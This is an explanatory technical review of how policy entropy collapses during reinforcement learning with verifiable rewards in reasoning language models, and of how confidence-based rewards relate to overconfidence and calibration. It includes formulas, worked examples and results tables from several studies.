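# Policy entropy collapse in reinforcement learning of reasoning language models, and the overconfidence that self-certainty rewards add

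## The training method and the measures of confidence

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a program can check. The model's predictions tend to narrow quickly during this training, an effect called entropy collapse, and its accuracy levels off soon afterwards. Researchers use the same few quantities to study what causes the collapse, which changes to the training rule prevent it, and how much more overconfident a model becomes when it is rewarded for its own certainty instead of for correct answers.

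### Rollouts, rewards and advantages

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form its next-token distribution. Software draws one token at random from this distribution and adds it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution for the next token. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, and a rollout is one complete response sampled from it during training. For a maths problem, a rollout often contains hundreds or thousands of tokens of working, followed by a final answer.

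Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named RLVR in *Tulu 3*. A response receives a fixed reward, 10 in their study and mostly 1 in later ones, if it passes a check, and zero if it fails. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the checker compares the last number in the response with the known answer. Neither the working nor an expression of doubt is rewarded by itself, so a lucky guess receives the same reward as a sound derivation that ends in the same number.

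Many of the experiments turn these rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy produces a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, and each rollout receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Here r̄ is the average reward in the group and s_r is the standard deviation of the rewards. All tokens of a rollout share its advantage. A positive value pushes their probabilities up, a negative one pushes them down.

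Suppose a problem has the answer 12 and the policy produces eight rollouts. Two end in 12, four in 15, one in 9 and one in 7. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Other splits of the same eight rollouts give other values:

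| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

In a group of rollouts, the rare outcome gets the largest update. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always answers correctly or almost always answers wrongly. When all eight rollouts have the same reward, there is nothing to compare, and Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) filter out such prompts in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*.

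Two further terms limit how far an update can go. The first clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, commonly to the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so that moving the probability further in the rewarded direction does not improve the training objective. The second penalizes divergence from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. The weight of this penalty is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and zero by default in the runs of Cui and colleagues. Because the penalty holds the policy close to its reference, this difference matters when comparing their entropy curves.

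### Policy entropy

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Cui and colleagues average it over the tokens that the policy itself generates on a set of training prompts D:

$$H = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v}\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\ln \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y is the rollout for prompt x, |y| is its length in tokens, v ranges over the tokens in the vocabulary, and π is the probability the policy assigns to v given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

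For a vocabulary of four tokens, a flat distribution, with a probability of 0.25 on each token, has an entropy of ln 4 = 1.39 nats. A peaked one, with 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of the others, has an entropy of 0.17 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive figure, the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. This number is 4 for the flat distribution and about 1.2 for the peaked one.

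Policy entropy fell towards zero in Cui and colleagues' runs when they did not intervene, but entropy does not measure correctness. A policy that always gave the wrong answer 15 to the problem above, in the same words, would have zero entropy. Entropy also depends on both uncertainty about the answer and variation in wording. A fall in entropy therefore does not by itself show overconfidence. That requires a measure of confidence that can be compared with the rate of correct answers.

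### Three kinds of confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sorts measures of confidence into three classes: token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among samples.

Token-based confidence is computed from the next-token distributions. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. This shrinks with length, so many studies use the geometric mean per token instead. The two measures can differ widely. For a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, the product is 0.13 and the geometric mean is 0.99. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that even in multiple-choice tests the result depends on which tokens count as the answer.

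Stated confidence is a figure, such as "80%", that the model writes when a prompt asks for one. It is the only one of the three measures that a user normally sees. In small models, it can give almost no information about whether an answer is right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when given a simple request, whether they are right or wrong. The entropy of the same models' token distributions separates right from wrong answers considerably better.

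Measuring confidence by agreement among samples requires many responses to one question. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) samples 50 responses, groups them by meaning, and uses the share of the most common answer as the confidence in that answer. The eight rollouts above would give a confidence of 0.5 in the answer 15. This measure describes the policy's behaviour on the question as a whole, not any single response.

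### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

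B_m is the set of answers in bin m, and acc and conf are their accuracy and average confidence. ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally. Positive calibration error (PCE), which Ma and colleagues also report, counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence ranks answers no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

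In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, fifty have a confidence of 0.80, and 45 of these are correct. The other fifty have a confidence of 0.70, and only 10 are correct. Average confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.55, so the model is overconfident overall. It is underconfident by 0.10 on the first fifty and overconfident by 0.50 on the rest, so ECE is 0.30 and PCE is 0.25. AUROC is still 0.85, because the correct answers mostly have the higher confidence. Adding 0.15 to every confidence would raise ECE to 0.35 but leave AUROC unchanged, a property of AUROC that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. A training method can therefore make a model more overconfident without harming its ability to rank its own answers.

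ECE can fall during training because accuracy rises, even if confidence stays the same. For example, if a model's confidence is always 0.95 and its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.35. Ma and colleagues introduce PCE partly for this reason, but it only partly solves the problem, because PCE equals ECE when every bin is overconfident. It is safer to look at average confidence and accuracy separately as well.

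### Why one kind of confidence cannot stand for another

The three kinds of confidence measure can give different results for the same model. A model may split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so that each wording has a low probability even though every sample names the same city. The reverse can happen when the model writes out its reasoning. By the last line of a rollout, the reasoning has nearly determined the answer, so the answer's tokens can have a probability near 1, even though another rollout for the same problem gives a different answer with similarly high probability. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models without post-training were underconfident by the agreement measure when they reasoned step by step on GSM8K. The most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of the samples gave it.

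Whether stated or token-based confidence is better calibrated can depend on the prompt used to measure token probability, even when the answer is fixed. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness constant, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. They tested five open models on four question sets, for 20 combinations. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change reversed which score had the lower ECE. It also changed how the token score ranked answers, raising its AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757.

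A result from RLVR itself shows what this means for claims about training. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with GRPO and averaged the outcome over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Measure | Token-based, before → after | Stated, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% → 60.4% | 46.4% → 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| PCE | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
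| AUROC | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

Training made the model more overconfident in its token probabilities and less overconfident in its statements, as measured by PCE, while calibration measured by ECE improved for both. Only the loss of discrimination is consistent with the common claim that RLVR damages a model's confidence. PCE by definition cannot exceed ECE on the same answers and bins, but here PCE is 0.362 and ECE is 0.248, so the two columns of results probably come from different calculations. The direction of change in PCE is therefore weaker evidence than it appears from the table.

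Developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on smaller open models.

### Rewards without labels

Some researchers compute the reward from the model's own outputs instead of a known answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides these rewards into those that use the model's certainty and those that use agreement among several responses.

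Self-certainty belongs to the certainty group. For a response o to a question q, and a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

$$\text{Self-certainty}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\text{KL}\bigl(U \,\|\, p_i\bigr) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,V}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\bigl(V\,p_{ij}\bigr)$$

where U is the uniform distribution, p_i is the next-token distribution at position i, and p_ij is the probability it gives to token j. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The flat four-token distribution from before has a self-certainty of 0, and the peaked one has 2.08 nats. Although both self-certainty and low entropy favour peaked distributions, they are not the same quantity.

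*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) introduced self-certainty as a way to choose the best of up to 64 finished responses. In the paper's tests, it separated correct from incorrect responses better than perplexity, a standard measure derived from the probabilities of the sampled tokens. But on maths problems with a clear final answer, picking the most self-certain response was less accurate than taking a majority vote. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) then proposed self-certainty as a training signal. Its method, Intuitor, replaces the reward in the GRPO advantage with self-certainty and uses no answer labels. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, the absolute size of the differences between scores does not affect the advantages. Scores between 2.07 and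 2.09 produce advantages as large as scores between 1 and 3 with the same relative spacing.

Self-certainty has no upper limit and is not a probability of being right. It therefore works for AUROC, which needs only a ranking, but not for ECE, which needs probabilities. Testing whether Intuitor makes a model overconfident requires one of the three other measures of confidence.

The majority-vote reward comes from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning. The method samples a group of responses, extracts their final answers, and treats the most common answer as if it were the correct one:

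$$R(\hat{y}_i) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_{\text{maj}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here ŷ_i is the final answer of response i, and ŷ_maj is the answer that gets the most votes, even if it doesn't get a majority. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. They used the questions from the test benchmarks themselves, but not the answers. Earlier self-training methods also selected responses by majority vote, but used them for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the selected text.

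The rewards can rank the same eight rollouts from the worked example very differently. Under the answer check, the two correct rollouts, which end in 12, each have an advantage of +1.73. Under the majority vote, they each have an advantage of −1, while the four ending in 15 each have +1. Self-certainty gives higher rewards to rollouts with more peaked token distributions, whether they end in 12, 15, 9 or 7.

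## What training logs show: entropy falls early and accuracy levels off

Cui and colleagues compared how policy entropy and accuracy on separate test problems changed during training for 11 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families. All were base models, trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The problems came from mathematics and programming, and the weaker models received easier ones to keep training stable. Apart from the usual clipping, the training objective included nothing to limit the fall in entropy, such as a bonus for high entropy or a reference-model penalty.

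### Most of the change comes early

In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero. Accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. Each run lasted 2,400 gradient steps, which are single updates of the model's parameters. The averages over the 11 models were:

| Part of the run | Share of the entropy loss | Share of the accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 steps | 73% | 76% |
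| First 800 steps | 94% | 93% |
| Last 1,600 steps | 6% | 7% |

These figures show that the last two thirds of the training brought little improvement. They are shares of the total change within a run, so they do not measure how much accuracy the models gained.

### A formula that links accuracy to entropy

Cui and colleagues then plotted accuracy against entropy for the successive checkpoints of each run, and found that a curve with two coefficients fitted the points closely:

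$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

In the equation R = b − a·e^H, R is accuracy on the test problems and H is policy entropy. The term e^H is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. Accuracy rises linearly as e^H falls, by a for each drop of one. When entropy reaches zero, e^H equals 1 and accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a, so the model cannot reach an accuracy of b.

As an illustration, suppose that a is 0.4 and b is 0.9:

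| Entropy (nats) | e^H | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.649 | 24.1% |
| 0.30 | 1.350 | 36.0% |
| 0.10 | 1.105 | 45.8% |
| 0.02 | 1.020 | 49.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |

This model gains almost 22 percentage points while its entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.1. After that it can gain only about 4 more, however long training continues. When it has lost 73% of its initial entropy, it has made 78% of its possible gain, close to the averages Cui and colleagues observed over the first 200 steps.

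At such low entropies, the exponential curve in this example is nearly straight, differing from a line by at most 1.6 percentage points between 0 and 0.5 nats. A close fit in this range is therefore good evidence that accuracy and entropy change roughly in proportion, but weak evidence for this particular formula.

The coefficients a and b depended on the model and its training data. The training algorithms GRPO, RLOO and PRIME produced the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B, although they calculate advantages differently. Within the Qwen2.5 family, Cui and colleagues found that a and b changed steadily with the logarithm of model size, so a developer could estimate a large model's final accuracy from runs on smaller ones.

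They also tested whether the start of a run predicts the rest. For the Qwen2.5 models, they fitted a and b to only the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The root mean square error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. For the final step, it was 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

These errors are small, but the test was easier than it sounds. The formula does not include time, so predicting the accuracy at a given step requires either knowing the entropy at that step or assuming it has reached zero. The 36 steps used for the fit also made up 15% of the training. In the average run, 73% of the entropy loss came in the first 8% of the gradient steps, so the fit probably covered most of the decline.

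Cui and colleagues describe the pattern as trading entropy for reward, and argue that more computing power brings little benefit once the entropy has run out. But they fitted the formula only to runs without intervention, and they note that studies with other starting models, or with training text from outside the policy, found different entropy patterns. When they changed the training rule to keep entropy higher, they saw no relationship between entropy and accuracy.

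### A run that kept its entropy

If the formula held for every run, a model that finished training with the entropy it started with would have gained no accuracy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) report a run close to this case in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Before training, the model's entropy on 1,000 sampled prompts was 0.37 nats. In one run, they added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below this value. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around 0.37 nats.

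Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US mathematics competition, kept rising in this run and overtook the run without the bonus, which had levelled off early. The results on all seven benchmarks are more mixed. Each accuracy below is an average over 64 responses per question:

| Measure | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats; final value for the trained models) | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
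| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 31.4% | 34.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.8% | 14.9% | 18.7% |
| MATH500 | 43.8% | 72.1% | 74.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 75.4% | 68.5% |
| Minerva Math | 14.4% | 31.1% | 31.7% |
| Average of the five mathematics sets | 20.4% | 45.0% | 45.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 3.6% | 12.4% | 6.3% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 22.7% | 29.8% | 29.7% |

The run with the bonus more than doubled the model's average math accuracy, while entropy ended only about 15% below its starting value. A large gain in accuracy therefore does not require a large loss of entropy, and the formula does not describe this run.

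However, the table gives little evidence that keeping entropy high raises the maximum accuracy. The lead on AIME 2024 is less than one question out of 30. Jin and colleagues used AIME 2025 to choose which checkpoint to evaluate, so its scores are a less independent test. The two runs score almost the same over the five mathematics sets, and the run with the bonus scored only about half as much as the other in programming.

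### Comparisons between runs

Jin and colleagues also trained the same model under other settings, including different clipping limits and numbers of updates per batch. Across 19 trained versions, final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88 nats, a nearly sixtyfold difference, while average accuracy in mathematics stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%.

They calculated rank correlations between entropy and accuracy for each benchmark, and repeated the exercise with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A value of +1 means that the models with higher entropy always have higher accuracy, and −1 means the reverse:

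| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +0.42 | −0.09 |
| AIME 2025 | +0.05 | −0.35 |
| MATH500 | +0.09 | −0.03 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | +0.03 |
| Minerva Math | −0.15 | −0.49 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.89 | −0.54 |
| IF-Eval | +0.63 | −0.83 |

For Qwen, the two strongest correlations are on programming and instruction following, which were not part of the training, and they have opposite signs. For Llama, the correlation on IF-Eval has the opposite sign from Qwen's. The Llama values are weaker evidence than they look, because their spacing is consistent with a comparison of only six models. With six models, a correlation of −0.83 is just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

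These results are consistent with the curves of Cui and colleagues, which follow one model through one training run. That model's entropy falls as its accuracy rises, but a finished model with lower entropy than another is not necessarily more accurate.

Entropy can matter even when its rank correlation with accuracy is weak. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found lower accuracy in mathematics both when entropy collapsed and when it grew very large, and the best results when it stayed in a stable range between these extremes. If accuracy peaks in the middle, the rank correlation can be close to zero.

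Two models can also have the same entropy but different accuracy. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. Entropy was nearly identical at every step, but the run with the larger batch performed much better throughout. The paper cites this result as evidence against Cui and colleagues' proposal that entropy predicts performance. At the least, the coefficients in Cui and colleagues' formula would have to depend on batch size as well as on the model and the data.

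Entropy early in training may be more informative than entropy at the end. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) followed 15 runs, with three random seeds for each of five starting checkpoints. Entropy at step 10 had a rank correlation of +0.82 with the best later pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten responses is correct. Single-response accuracy before reinforcement learning had a correlation of −0.75 with the same measure, and the checkpoint with the highest initial accuracy led to the worst outcome. But the five checkpoints had received different amounts of supervised fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning could have lowered both their entropy and their capacity to improve, in which case low entropy would predict poor results without causing them.

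### Larger models and longer runs

Studies from late 2025 and 2026 have found the same early fall in larger models and in agents, which are models that use tools to complete tasks in several steps. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on tasks that included AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps. GRPO removed nearly 90% of the entropy. Total entropy over a run predicted test accuracy better than final entropy did, and runs that differed only in their last steps performed about equally well. The relationship was stronger on AppWorld than on competition mathematics. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's developers had already optimized it heavily for such mathematics, leaving less to discover.

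Petrenko and colleagues also found that part of the fall in entropy can come from rounding in the training software. Many training programs round the model's outputs to a 16-bit number format, which biases the probability ratios used in clipping and pushes entropy down. In one AppWorld setting, entropy collapsed even though the training rule allowed larger increases than decreases in token probability. After they removed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose instead. They conclude that some collapses in earlier studies may have been numerical artefacts. It is hard to say how many without knowing the precision each study used.

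The speed at which entropy falls varies widely. In *STARE* (2026), which covers models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the entropy of a GRPO baseline approached zero within 1,000 steps. When the paper's method held entropy near 0.3 nats, accuracy kept improving past step 1,000 and peaked at step 5,000. But in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the baseline's entropy declined gradually and was still just below 0.2 at step 5,000.

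He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, started from the same small model and saw no collapse. They trained it with GRPO for 4,380 steps and changed the usual clipping only by raising the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, a technique called clip-higher. Later in the run, entropy fluctuated between 1.0 and 1.6 nats without a lasting trend. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28% to 58% on the training curve, and from 29.9% to 52.6% in the final evaluation. This is the clearest long run in which accuracy kept improving without a collapse. There was no matching run with ordinary clipping, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the higher entropy.

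Two reports on agents fall between these extremes. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the entropy of a search agent fell 63%, from 0.188 to 0.070, over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the reward of a software engineering agent rose from 0.35 and levelled off at a stable peak, while its entropy declined steadily but did not collapse. However, reward during training is a less direct measure than accuracy on new problems.

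### Whether lost entropy causes the plateau

The logs establish that entropy and accuracy often change together, and that both usually change most at the start. At least three explanations fit this pattern:

- A policy with little entropy produces nearly the same responses each time, so it may find no new solutions to learn from. In this case, the loss of entropy causes the plateau.
- Learning may cause the fall in entropy. Rewarding answers that the policy already favours concentrates its probability on them, an effect that theory traces to the covariance between log-probability and advantage. Entropy would then stop falling because learning had slowed.
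- The training problems may have little left to teach the model, which would slow both changes at once.

Even a formula that fits the two curves accurately cannot distinguish between these explanations. To do that, researchers need to change entropy in training runs and compare the results.

The timing in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) favours the first explanation. Under GRPO, entropy was mostly gone after about 175 steps, and the test score levelled off at about the same time. With the paper's own method, entropy stayed stable and the score kept improving. But a method that maintains entropy also changes which tokens the updates favour, and that could explain the improvement.

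*HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) studies training with very few examples. In its experiments, several methods kept entropy at moderate levels but still scored well below the method the paper proposes, so the level of entropy alone cannot explain the difference in scores. It also cannot explain why Jin and colleagues obtained almost the same average accuracy in mathematics with final entropies of 0.02 and 0.31 nats.

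In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by the equivalent of a coin toss, regardless of whether the answer was correct. With ordinary clipping, entropy fell steadily and accuracy on MATH500 sometimes declined. Without clipping, entropy rose and accuracy often improved. With clipping and harder training problems, accuracy fluctuated with little overall gain. The paper concludes that neither a rise nor a fall in entropy determines what happens to accuracy. Random rewards are an unusual case, but the results are evidence against a literal reading of the trade of entropy for accuracy that Cui and colleagues describe, because with clipping the policy lost entropy without reliably becoming more accurate.

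## Theory: why rewarding correct answers lowers entropy

Learning can itself lower entropy. A training step that rewards correct answers narrows the policy's distribution if correct responses are already more likely than wrong ones, and widens it if they are less likely.

### From logits to entropy

For every token a that could come next, the model computes a number z_a, the token's logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

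$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

A training step changes each logit by a small amount Δz_a. Cui and colleagues derive the effect on entropy with a proof adapted from Liu (2025), which has three steps:

1. The derivative of ln π_a with respect to z_b is 1 − π_b if a and b are the same token, and −π_b otherwise. Raising one logit therefore raises the probability of its own token and lowers all the others.
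2. Applying this to the entropy H = −Σ π_a ln π_a gives the slope of entropy for each logit, −π_b(ln π_b + H). The slope is negative when π_b is greater than e^(−H). Since e^H is the equivalent number of equally likely tokens, e^(−H) is the probability each of them would have. Raising the logit of a token above this level lowers entropy, and raising the logit of a token below it increases entropy.
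3. For small changes, the total effect is the sum of each slope times the change in its logit. Because H is minus the average of ln π, this sum is a covariance:

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_b \pi_b\,(\ln \pi_b + H)\,\Delta z_b = -\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl(\ln \pi_a,\ \Delta z_a\bigr)$$

The covariance weights each token by its probability under the policy. When the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

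### How the reward changes the logits

The next step is to express Δz in terms of the reward. Let A_a be the advantage of choosing token a in a given context, and η the step size. Cui and colleagues give the result for two training rules. Plain policy gradient follows the slope of the expected reward and changes each logit by ηπ_aA_a. The factor π_a is there because the policy samples likely tokens more often. Natural policy gradient rescales the step according to how much it changes the distribution, and the factor drops out, leaving ηA_a. The changes in entropy are then:

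$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl(\ln \pi_a,\ \pi_a A_a\bigr) \quad \text{(policy gradient)}$$

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl(\ln \pi_a,\ A_a\bigr) \quad \text{(natural policy gradient)}$$

Developers rarely train language models with natural policy gradient, because it needs slow second-order computations. But its formula is simpler, and Cui and colleagues use it as a guide for GRPO and similar methods.

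As an example, suppose that the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and that this choice decides whether the answer is correct. The entropy is 0.50 nats. If the common token is the correct one, the average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2 for the common token and −0.8 for the rare one. With only two tokens, the covariance is the product of the two probabilities, the difference in log-probability and the difference in advantage:

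$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times (\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.2) \times (0.2 - (-0.8)) = 0.16 \times 1.386 \times 1 = 0.22$$

Under natural policy gradient, entropy therefore falls by about 0.22η. If the rare token is correct, the advantages are −0.2 for the common token and 0.8 for the rare one. The covariance changes sign, so entropy rises by 0.22η. Under plain policy gradient, both changes are about a third as large, at 0.07η.

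GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.4 here. The advantages become 0.5 and −2, and the change in entropy grows to about 0.55η. Repeating the calculation for other probabilities shows how the effect depends on the policy's confidence:

| Probability of the common, correct token | Fall in entropy | Fall with GRPO's standardization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
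| 0.6 | 0.10η | 0.20η |
| 0.8 | 0.22η | 0.55η |
| 0.9 | 0.20η | 0.66η |
| 0.99 | 0.05η | 0.46η |
| 0.999 | 0.007η | 0.22η |

The fall in entropy shrinks as the common token approaches certainty, which fits the sharp early drop and slow later decline in the training logs. Standardization keeps the fall larger for longer, and at a probability of 0.99 it makes the effect ten times as strong. But these figures assume a very large group of rollouts. In groups of eight, a policy with a probability of 0.99 gives the same answer all eight times in about 92% of cases, and those groups produce no update.

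### Why the fall is the usual case

Training covers many such choices, and the common token is not always the correct one. If it is correct in a share q of them, the average change under natural policy gradient is

$$\Delta H \approx -0.22\,\eta\,\bigl(q - (1-q)\bigr) = -0.22\,\eta\,(2q - 1)$$

Entropy falls when q is above one half, stays the same at one half, and rises below it. With q = 0.9 it falls by 0.18η on average, and with q = 0.3 it rises by 0.09η. A pretrained model is usually right when it is confident, at least on problems of suitable difficulty, so its entropy falls.

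Entropy falls even if the policy is perfectly calibrated. In this example, a calibrated policy would have q = 0.8, and its entropy would fall by 0.13η. Petrenko and colleagues make a similar point about training that uses fresh rollouts for every update. This avoids the extra drop in entropy that comes from reusing old rollouts, but entropy still decreases if the starting model's probabilities already match the rewards well.

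A positive covariance shows that more probable responses tend to be better, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration. Cui and colleagues interpret a high covariance early in training as a sign that the policy's confidence is well calibrated. But a policy that is right in only 60% of the choices where it gives the common token a probability of 0.8 is overconfident, and its covariance is also positive on average.

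Chen, Li and colleagues tested coin-toss rewards, which are unrelated to the responses. The covariance in the formula is then zero on average, so entropy should not drift in either direction. In their runs, however, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, so something outside the formula can also change entropy.

### What the derivation assumes

The proof treats every combination of context and token as having its own free logit. In a real model, all logits come from the same parameters, so changing one changes others. Petrenko and colleagues derive a version without this assumption:

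$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a,\,a'\sim\pi}\bigl[A(a)\,L(a')\,u(a)^{\top}u(a')\bigr]$$

Here α is the step size, L(a') is the log-probability of token a' minus its average, and u(a) is the gradient of ln π(a) with respect to the model's parameters. The product of two gradients measures how much an update that favours token a also favours token a'. If a rare, correct token shares many parameters with a common one, rewarding the rare token can raise the probability of both, and entropy may rise less than the simple formula predicts. When the gradients of different tokens are independent, the expression reduces to the policy-gradient form above. The expression describes an update in only one context, while a real update combines thousands.

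The derivation is also a first-order approximation, which holds for small steps. In the two-token example with η = 0.1, entropy falls by exactly 0.0223 nats, and the approximation gives 0.0222. With η = 1, entropy falls by 0.21 nats when the common token is correct and rises by 0.17 when the rare token is correct, while the formula gives 0.22 for both changes. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that higher-order terms are negligible in practice because learning rates are around one millionth. This argument is only partly convincing, because the learning rate applies to the model's parameters, and a tiny step in billions of them can move a logit by much more than one millionth.

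The covariance formula also omits shifts in which contexts the policy visits and includes only the entropy change within each context. Policy entropy is averaged over the tokens the policy generates, so it depends on which contexts the policy reaches as well as how uncertain it is in each one. If training leads the policy towards passages where it is already certain, average entropy falls. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) separates the full gradient of a response's entropy into these two effects.

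### The check on Qwen2.5-7B

Cui and colleagues compared the covariance with the measured change in entropy while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. They used fresh rollouts for each update and did not use the clipped objective. They treated the prompt as the context and the whole response as a single action, and divided each response's log-probability by the response's length. They then calculated the covariance within each group of rollouts and averaged it over the batch.

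The covariance and the fall in entropy followed very similar curves, starting large and then settling at a lower level. The covariance stayed positive throughout, which matches the continuing decline in entropy. When the researchers sorted the prompts into three groups by accuracy, the easier groups had higher covariance. On hard prompts, the policy's most likely responses are correct less often, so q is closer to one half and rewards have less effect on entropy.

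The result supports the theorem but does not test it exactly. The theorem concerns the distribution over the next token, while the measurement uses whole responses and length-adjusted probabilities. The comparison also relies on the shapes of two curves rather than a predicted number of nats. A third factor that declined during training could produce similar curves.

Cui and colleagues also calculated a covariance contribution for each token in the first training step, this time with the natural-gradient formula and averages taken over the whole batch:

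| Tokens, ranked by contribution | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 |
| All | 0.003 |

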